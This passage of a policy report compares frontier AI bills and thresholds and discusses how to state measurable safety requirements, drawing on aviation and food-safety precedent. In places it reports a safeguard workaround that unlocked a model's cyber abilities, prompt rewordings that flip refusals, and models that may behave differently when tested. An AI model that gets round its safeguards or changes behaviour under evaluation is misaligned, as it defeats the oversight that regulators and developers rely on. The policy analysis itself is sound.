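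### The three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals in Congress as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Independent organisations, not government staff, would verify the models. Whether the licence amounted to certification in the aviation sense would depend on how clearly the regulator stated what a model had to achieve.

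The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and one Republican outlined on November 19, would stop just short of licensing. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the outline as a floor that states could build on. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

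The difference between blocking and approving matters most when the evidence is unclear. If the regulator is undecided, a licensing law keeps the model off the market, while a power to block lets the developer go ahead. Early testing would give officials more time to decide, but with only a power to block, they would still have to act to stop the release.

The SAFE AI Act also goes further than the others in regulating development itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow or what inputs go into development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The types of requirement could differ greatly, since a cap on capability growth would let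 developers choose their methods, while a cap on computing power would restrict a particular way of making progress. CAISI would need a defensible measure for either cap. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately.

Hashim and colleagues consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with support from both parties (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). That version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers over catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill to allow stronger state laws, but Obernolte has so far not formally backed the revision.

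Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This specifies a result and leaves the method open, but it is much harder to verify than FSIS's 7-log10 reduction because there is no agreed way to estimate either the benefits or the risk. And because benefits count, a more useful model could carry more risk and still pass.

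For developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, an independent verification organisation would judge whether mitigation was acceptable. Each verifier would have to propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a government licence, whereas in aviation the manufacturer proposes a means of compliance. The verifier would also have to explain how its methods would keep up with changes in the technology. The government would have to revoke its licence if those methods became obsolete, whereas ASTM only has to vote on each standard again within five years.

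In statements published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argued of AI rules that "freezing them in place won't work." The bill leaves the tests easy to replace, but a developer could not know what "acceptable" meant until a verifier applied the term, and two verifiers might judge similar models differently.

The July text also has a rough equivalent of aviation's rules on modified designs. Changes such as releasing a model's weights, adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model count as a "substantial modification" if they call for a new risk assessment. These examples concern how people can use the model, so a change could count even if the underlying model stayed the same. The regulator would have 180 days to write the criteria.

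### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

A frontier AI law must also define which models it covers. Most of these laws start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while California, New York and the July FRONTIER Act use 10²⁶. The higher threshold first appeared in US policy in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025.

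For large language models, a common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that this model had systemic risk. In California, it would not count as a frontier model.

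Lawmakers had good reasons to choose compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Officials can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, and most universities and small firms can't afford enough compute to be covered by the law.

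But compute measures what goes into a model and is only a proxy for what the model can do. The proxy is prescriptive in the sense that it rests on an assumption that developers will keep getting dangerous capabilities in roughly the way they did when lawmakers picked the threshold. The old Part 23 rested on a similar assumption when it sorted airplanes partly by weight and engine type. Amendment 64 replaced those criteria with measures closer to the harm a crash could do.

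Better training methods make training compute a weaker proxy for ability. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 8 × 10²⁵ next year, already below the US threshold, and would be down to the EU's 10²⁵ after four years. Its abilities, and any danger they posed, would be the same. An airplane manufacturer that removed seats to reach an easier certification level might lose customers. A developer that trained more efficiently would avoid the law without losing customers, and would also save money.

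Developers can also improve results by using more computation after training, such as by having a model reason longer about a problem or make many attempts and keep the best. Making 100 attempts instead of one uses roughly 100 times as much computation on that problem but does not change the training total. The July FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training in which models often learn to reason at length, but it does not count computation at the time of use. Its definition also does not mention the computation used for a larger model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one (distillation).

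The EU partly avoids these problems by making its threshold a presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets the threshold or will do so, but it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act such as benchmark performance and number of users. The Commission said in its guidance that its Joint Research Centre was studying how to classify these models. The California law and the FRONTIER Act instead make the number part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations does not count as one, however dangerous it proves to be.

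The laws also use financial thresholds to decide which developers have the most duties. New York originally used compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState, but the 2026 amendments switched to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A revenue threshold is easy to audit and exempts small companies, but it can also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has built a powerful model and sells very little.

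| Law or bill | Training compute | Financial test for added duties | Who can change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption | None | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | The legislature |
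| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A Commerce Department official, but only upwards |

The Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and the Act cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to pass an amendment to adopt them.

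The July FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce official review the figure at least every two years and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed 10²⁶, which is a reason to raise the figure if the law is meant for a handful of leading developers. But there is also a reason to lower it, because better algorithms allow smaller training runs to produce models with dangerous abilities. The official could raise the figure but not lower it, so if a model trained below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass a law to bring the figure down.

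## The case for and against specific rules for frontier AI

The laws now in force leave most of the technical detail to developers. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues defended this approach as a starting point, but only if regulators watched developers closely and made the requirements more specific as they learned.

Under this proposal, the law would first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would check how each developer did this, and regulators could order changes. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would urgently build the expertise this requires, and turn more of the principles into rules as best practices emerged.

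California and New York have adopted only part of this, since neither state requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. The EU comes closer, because its AI Office supervises how developers mitigate systemic risk.

Schuett and colleagues rest their proposal on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are at an early stage.
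- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

They accept that a regulator might do better with more rules if any of these assumptions is wrong. They also admit that the assumption about incentives could support either side. A company that would interpret a principle in its own favour might also look for loopholes in a rule, as Volkswagen did with limits on diesel emissions.

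### Why evaluations and security get different answers

Schuett and colleagues choose the level of detail separately for each requirement. They first set a limit on how specific it should be, based on how well people understand the risk, whether a particular action clearly reduces it, how much firms need legal certainty, and how far firms' interests match the public's. They then decide whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should supply the detail, preferring whichever has the expertise, can update it quickly enough, and has incentives that suit the rule's purpose.

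They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. For capability evaluations, they would keep the requirement abstract even in voluntary standards. The main difficulty is elicitation, or getting a model to show everything it can do, for example by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. An evaluator who does this badly will underestimate the model. The best technique varies between models, and a developer's own staff usually know their model best. A law could still say which kinds of capability to test, involve outside evaluators, and require developers to use the results when deciding whether to release a model.

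They would make the rules for protecting model weights from theft more specific. Security depends on the details of each company's systems, and researchers are still unsure which attacks unique to AI would work. But governments have long protected secrets from foreign spies, and some of what they know is classified. Experts had already used such knowledge to draft fairly prescriptive guidelines for AI. Regulators and standards bodies could therefore write useful requirements with help from national security agencies.

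In 2024, the case for specific rules was stronger for AI security than for evaluations, even though both fields were young. The main reason is that governments knew more than companies about some of the groups that might steal models, but less about evaluations. Requirements for evaluations should therefore become more specific as governments learn to test models themselves.

This has begun in cybersecurity. The June 2026 executive order provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). CAISI also has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models for national security risks before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The US government can probably specify a cyber evaluation in more detail now than Schuett and colleagues expected. However, a secret benchmark does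 little for legal certainty, which is one of the main reasons to have a rule.

### What the Fable 5 dispute tested

The argument depends mainly on assuming that developers are best placed to improve safety and that regulators can judge practices they could not have written. The export controls of June 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions.

The dispute concerned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. Amazon researchers had found a way around safeguards that limited its use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a more serious problem, reporting that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked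 the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

On June 12, the government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

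The assumption about developers still holds in a weaker form. Outsiders found the flaw, but Anthropic brought the model back with new safeguards. Other companies may be as good as the developer at finding weaknesses, even if the developer is still best placed to fix them. This supports requiring outside testing, which Schuett and colleagues already recommend, much more than it supports having a regulator prescribe the safeguards.

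The assumption about regulators has weaker support. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5 with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government then restricted the model, and Anthropic said it never received detailed written support for the government's reasons. Less than three weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

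Officials may have had good reasons for each decision, including the discovery of the workaround. But they published no standard for judging the model too dangerous or safe enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether they judged well. Anthropic concluded that the industry needs "a consistent way to assess and fix" such workarounds, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Schuett and colleagues are probably right that an official can recognise a good safeguard without being able to design one. But the official still needs some idea of what failure rate is acceptable, and nobody had agreed on one.

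Schuett and colleagues argued that frontier developers are rich enough to bear uncertainty, but the dispute showed that uncertainty also affects their customers. Anthropic could do without its newest models for nearly three weeks, but the Cato Institute points out that businesses around the world rely on these products too. Many of those businesses have far less money.

### When a detailed rule is worth its cost

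A regulator that knows enough to write a good rule may still find that writing it costs too much. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards, when someone judges what they did. (A "standard" here is a general legal duty, unlike ASTM's technical documents.) Rules usually cost more to write because the regulator must work out the answer in advance. General duties cost more to apply because each firm must work out what the law expects and officials must judge each case.

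Suppose a detailed rule for evaluating models costs $10 million to research and write, and $0.2 million to apply to each model. A general duty costs only $1 million to write, but $1.1 million to apply to each model. These figures are invented. In millions of dollars, the total costs for n models are:

Detailed rule: 10 + 0.2n

General duty: 1 + 1.1n

The rule and the duty cost the same for ten models. For four models, the rule costs $10.8 million and the duty $5.4 million. For 100 models, the rule costs $30 million and the duty $111 million. The lower cost of rules when there are many cases is one reason governments set speed limits for millions of drivers instead of judging each driver's speed individually.

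The speed of change is a better argument against detailed rules for frontier AI than the small number of developers. Whether a detailed rule costs less than a general duty depends on how many decisions officials make before the rule goes out of date. If five developers each released four models a year, officials would make 20 decisions, and the rule would cost $14 million in its first year, against $23 million for the duty. If officials had to rewrite the rule from scratch every three months, it would cost $44 million.

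This arithmetic leaves out the harm the law is meant to prevent. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out in advance what it requires. A duty to keep to "acceptable risk" does little good if a developer learns what that means only after a disaster.

Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its level of detail. A statute can set a general requirement whose details are decided before anyone faces the danger. The FAA does this when it settles a detailed standard with a manufacturer before certifying the airplane. An AI regulator could do the same by deciding each case before release. The approval of Fable 5 left later developers very little to follow, but if a regulator published its reasons, they could use a method that had already passed, and the general duty would gradually become easier to apply.

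### The case against general duties

Schuett and colleagues concede that compliance with principles is harder to verify than compliance with rules, and that principles often cost more to enforce. They also acknowledge that principles can make it unclear who is responsible and give officials room to act arbitrarily.

When a developer calls its safeguards adequate and an official disagrees, a specific rule means the official only has to show that the developer skipped a required step. Under a general duty, the official has to show that the safeguards were not good enough, and may have to argue with the people who built the model and hold most of the evidence. If each developer has defined "adequate" in its own framework, the official has no common practice to compare the safeguards with. The developer's own view can then effectively become the law unless someone has the means to challenge it.

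General duties can also favour large firms. A company with a big legal department can negotiate over what a duty means and risk a dispute if that fails. A smaller company may have to either overspend on precautions or guess what officials will accept. A published checklist could be cheaper for it, as FSIS's cooking tables were for small meat plants.

Fines may not be enough to ensure compliance. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology firms often treat them as a routine expense. Drug companies have a stronger reason to comply, because they cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

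### What a veto adds

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI. It defines this as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next stage. Because the firm needs approval, it tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely. It also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since much of its future profit depends on products that still need approval. Frontier developers' future profits depend at least as heavily on their next models.

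Firms are less diligent once they have their approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. This is a reason to worry about letting AI developers release a model first and complete the evidence later.

Even so, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI is ready for such a system. A drug is an identifiable molecule, whereas customers can change what an AI model does by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools. Drug regulators know that many drugs strain the liver, and they can count injuries in large trials. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and evaluators tend to test for dangers they have already imagined. Frontier AI also has far fewer examiners than banking, where US agencies employ more than 60,000.

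The FDA gained its veto over drugs in stages. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and it required proof that they work only after 1962. This history seems to support Schuett and colleagues' plan to start with looser requirements and learn. But crises drove some of the changes, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape. They say stricter regulation may have to come first for those risks.

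*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further, urging governments to seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI and setting out steps they should take before applying it. Supporters of this approach therefore share Schuett and colleagues' wish to build capacity quickly, but they want governments to use that capacity to approve or reject frontier models.

### Who would get through the gate

Critics of approval worry that officials and large companies would misuse it. The Cato Institute expects regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, and fears that officials would punish companies they disliked. It thinks the danger is greater for AI than for most products because models can produce political speech. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed approval earlier, in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*.

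Approval could entrench large companies even if every official were honest. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, it would take 0.04% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion a year and 40% for a rival with $50 million. Carpenter and Ezell expect large companies to cope better with heavy reporting requirements. They also suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can keep track of them. That would give the regulator little reason to welcome many new firms. Exempting small developers would help, but it has the same weakness as the revenue thresholds in current laws.

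Anthropic has backed a legal power to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Its support is weak evidence either way. A critic could say that a leading company wants a barrier against its rivals, but a company that had just lost access to its own market without a published standard would have reason to want such a standard regardless of its rivals.

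The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it considers the current informal system worse in some ways, because a formal process created by Congress would at least require officials to give public reasons and allow appeals. As a compromise, a law could set general requirements for how developers make a model safe and detailed ones for how officials reach a decision, including deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal.

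### What each side would have to show

Supporters of principles need an example of a regulator that rejected a frontier developer's practice, publicly explained why, got the developer to adopt a better one, and treated the developer's competitors the same way. The Fable 5 dispute is not such an example because the reasons remain private.

The case for detailed rules depends on identifying safeguards that reduce risk across different models and stay useful for much longer than the rule takes to write. Securing model weights is a promising candidate. Reporting is an even easier case. Schuett and colleagues would already make reporting duties quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it.

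Supporters of approval have to find tests that predict harm outside the laboratory, and a regulator able to refuse a powerful company. They must also show that a capable newcomer could afford to apply. Opponents need to show that the first serious harms would be small and visible enough for officials to correct after release. This claim is plausible for many faults in a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. The claim is much harder to defend for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

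## How to state a measurable safety requirement for an AI model

An inspector can enforce a performance-based requirement only if it specifies a harm, a limit on that harm, a unit of exposure and a method of measurement. The cooking standard for poultry specifies all four: the harm is live *Salmonella*, the limit is a one in ten million chance of survival, the unit is a single organism, and the method is a laboratory count. A duty to keep an AI model's risk "acceptable" specifies at most the harm.

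### How aviation sets failure rates

The FAA grades each possible failure of an airplane's systems by its effects, and requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. On the scale in *AC 25.1309-1B*, an FAA advisory circular for airliners, a major failure significantly reduces safety margins. A hazardous one could kill or seriously injure a few people, and a catastrophic one would kill two or more, usually with the loss of the airplane.

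The unit of exposure is the flight hour. An applicant predicts how many times a failure would occur over the working lives of all airplanes of the type, then divides by the total hours they would fly. For a catastrophic failure in an airliner, the rate should be about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. If 1,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 90 million hours and have an expected 0.09 failures at that rate.

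The FAA has allowed higher failure rates for small airplanes. The table compares the airliner figures with those in *AC 23.1309-1E*, the FAA's 2011 guidance on the old Part 23. Each figure is the approximate maximum rate per flight hour for a single type of failure.

| Airplane | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I: typically one piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
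| Class II: typically turbine or several engines, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Class III: typically over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Class IV: typically commuter airplanes | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Airliners | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA worked out the limit of 10⁻⁶ for the lightest airplanes from their accident record. In poor visibility, these airplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours from operational and airframe causes. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the airplane's systems. The FAA assumed that an airplane had about ten different failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally between them:

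10⁻⁴ × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

Heavier airplanes had fewer fatal accidents, so the FAA gave them lower limits. It started from the safety record of existing airplanes, so it never had to decide from scratch how many deaths were acceptable.

Stricter limits would not necessarily have made small airplanes safer. The FAA had earlier applied reliability standards from its airliner rules to small airplanes, and the extra cost discouraged owners from installing equipment that would probably have prevented more accidents than it caused. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by setting a reliability standard so strict that the cost of meeting it discourages developers from using a helpful safeguard.

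### What to limit in a frontier model

A limit for a frontier AI model could apply to the probability of harm, what the model can do, or how well its safeguards work.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines limits on the probability of harm, or risk thresholds. The UK nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. Industries that use two such limits typically require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

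Risk thresholds let a regulator compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths. They also commit a developer to a limit before it sees its results. Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, that each success would kill 10,000 people, and that a model raises each group's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. The model would add

10 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year

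If the limit were 50 deaths, the model could raise the chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. But these inputs are invented, and a regulator would have trouble finding real ones. If 100 groups tried instead of ten, the same model would add 2,000 deaths.

Koessler and colleagues accept that this is the main weakness of risk thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, who know more about who might misuse them. A company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate if it needs one to release its model. A regulator could make a biased estimate harder to produce by requiring separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions about models but not determine them until the estimates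 become more reliable.

Developers have mostly proposed limits on capability. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies that named dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, and tied them to extra safeguards. All three have since revised their policies. The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach.

A developer can test a capability much more easily than it can estimate a risk. But the same capability is more dangerous if more people want to misuse it or society is less prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely that harm was. They recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, model the routes to harm, and set the capability threshold where the risk would exceed that level. Even rough estimates could help, for example by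 showing that a company's threshold for cyberattacks allows 100 times as much harm as its threshold for biological weapons.

Capability tests also have sampling error. A trial might test the limit on how much better novices may do with a model than with only the internet. With 50 people in each group, about a fifth of whom succeed, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take nearly 500 people in each group. The requirement therefore has to specify whether a model passes when the result is inconclusive. If a model passes unless the trial shows that it exceeds the limit, its developer benefits from running a small trial. Requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the limit gives the developer a reason to pay for a large one.

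Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the decision to release it depends on its safeguards. Company policies require these safeguards to be adequate, and judging whether they are requires a second limit. That kind of limit was missing in the Fable 5 dispute.

The unit of exposure matters a great deal for safeguards. Suppose that in a million conversations, ten users ask for help with a weapon and five get it. The safeguards fail in one conversation in 200,000, but in half of the attempts. If harmless use grew tenfold, the failure rate per conversation would fall to about one in two million, but each attempt would still have the same chance of success. A developer could therefore meet a limit per conversation just by attracting more harmless customers.

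Counting failures per attempt is better, but an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until one version works and then share it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to a prompt's form made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A regulator might therefore do better to require that a skilled team, given a stated number of hours, be unable to find a method that reliably gets past the safeguards. An evaluator could run that test, although the result would be hard to convert into expected deaths.

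### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Suppose that a requirement does set a maximum failure rate, and a developer wants to meet it by testing alone. Let p be the true probability that a trial ends in failure. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a run this clean would have only a 5% chance of happening:

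(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials with no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million requires about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if the plan allows for one failure.

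A developer can run three million automated conversations, but it would struggle to make them independent and representative of real use. A million rewordings of the same 100 questions are closer to 100 trials than to a million. Software would have to grade most of the answers, and if it misses one kind of failure, it will probably miss it throughout the test. The developer also has to predict how people will use the model, though users often find uses that nobody expected. Finally, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

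Even a model that met the limit could fail often. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 100 failures a day.

For equipment that runs continuously, the bound is 3/T per hour after T hours without a failure. Proving a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of flying by one airplane. A thousand hours of test flights without a failure would show only that the rate was below three in 1,000 per hour. The FAA says it is not appropriate to apply probability values to a typical certification flight test, because the sample is too small.

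Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing alone could not establish such low failure rates for software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for T hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t), which is only one in two when t equals T. They found that other evidence, such as good development practice, could add some confidence but not enough to support a figure like 10⁻⁹.

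Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached the same conclusion about testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected a common proposal to avoid the problem by running several separately written versions of a program together. Different programmers can make the same mistakes, and proving that the versions fail independently at such low rates would also take an impractical amount of testing.

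Levy and Perl propose a statistical method for estimating how likely a neural network is to fail. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. A testing tool then makes many small random changes to an input and records, for each change, the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tool can calculate the probability of a failure even if it has never observed one.

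This method gets below the 3/n bound by assuming the shape of the curve. Rare failures are in the far tail, where there are few samples to check the assumption. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of exact answers on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. They acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold, including for language models given text with random typing errors, and they exclude deliberate attacks. Their division of labour is still a good one for AI law because it separates the public decision about how much risk to accept from the technical question of whether a model meets the limit.

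### What a safety case adds

Airliner manufacturers can support a figure of 10⁻⁹ because they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an airplane has two independent hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate engineers can measure in service. The chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If an applicant cannot show that they are, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely.

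Software does not fit this calculation, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so it relies on development assurance, which means checking how the firm writes its requirements, designs the system and verifies the result. The checks become more rigorous as the possible harm increases, from level D to level A. Even aviation's most precise performance-based requirement therefore depends partly on rules about a firm's process.

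Levy and Perl report that no recorded commercial crash has resulted from a failure of software certified under the main aviation standard. That record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. The software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes before they crashed worked largely as its designers had specified.

A safety case for a frontier model would also build its conclusion from smaller pieces. The developer states a main claim, divides it into claims that together support it, and gives evidence for each. For biological weapons, the main claim might be that offering the model through the developer's own servers adds no more than a stated amount of risk. It could depend on four others:

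- Without safeguards, the model gives novices no more than a measured amount of help.
- Skilled attackers need at least a stated amount of effort to get past the safeguards.
- The developer will find and close new workarounds within a stated time.
- Nobody will steal the model's weights and run it without safeguards.

A reviewer can challenge each claim separately and see how much depends on it. For example, if the weights are poorly protected, excellent filters on the developer's servers are much less reassuring. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to examine the reasoning behind a company's risk estimates.

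The structure also shows how doubts add up. If each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. Layers of safeguards, like the two hydraulic systems, may not fail independently. Suppose the model's refusal training lets through one harmful request in 100, and a separate filter misses one in 100. Together they let through one in 10,000 if they fail independently, but one in 100 if the same disguise gets past both.

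Much of a safety case still rests on judgement. Someone has to decide whether the list of routes to harm is complete, whether the proxy tasks are similar enough to the real ones, and how hard an attacker would try. The FAA likewise says its probabilities are meant to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. A developer can make its judgements easier to correct by stating in advance what would prove them wrong. If a developer assumes that experts would need several weeks to find a workaround, and a user publishes one after an afternoon's work, the developer should have to withdraw the claim and reconsider the release.

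### Machine-learned components in aircraft

Aviation authorities face a narrower version of this problem as manufacturers try to put machine learning into aircraft. Engineers can trace ordinary certified software back to written requirements, but they cannot do this for each part of a trained model because its behaviour comes from data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing its AI guidance in stages. Its 2021 concept paper covered AI that assists a person. *EASA Concept Paper* (Soudain, 2024) added systems that work with people as a team. It dealt mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third edition that would add reinforcement learning and operations where the human user may not be present. It took comments until August 12.

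The concept papers are guidance, and binding rules will take some time yet. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to public comments on them in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

A developer must define where the component will operate and show that it works there. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA describes this as evidence that the system performs safely "within its declared operational domain." The developer must also show that its data represent that domain. For a camera system that recognises runways, the domain might be limited to daylight and to certain distances and types of weather. The developer would need enough images of each combination, and a way to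 alert the pilot when conditions fell outside the limits.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a more detailed standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only supervised models that finish learning before they enter service, and it excludes functions that need more rigorous assurance than level C. On the FAA's 2011 scale for small airplanes, level C was enough for a primary system whose failure would be catastrophic in the lightest class, but in commuter airplanes it was enough only for one whose failure would be major. Manufacturers might therefore be able to give machine learning more responsibility in a small airplane than in a large one.

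The committee began work in 2019, and its first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. It planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but in October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of December 31. The committee expects to publish a separate report on reinforcement learning in June 2027.

### Where a general-purpose model does not fit

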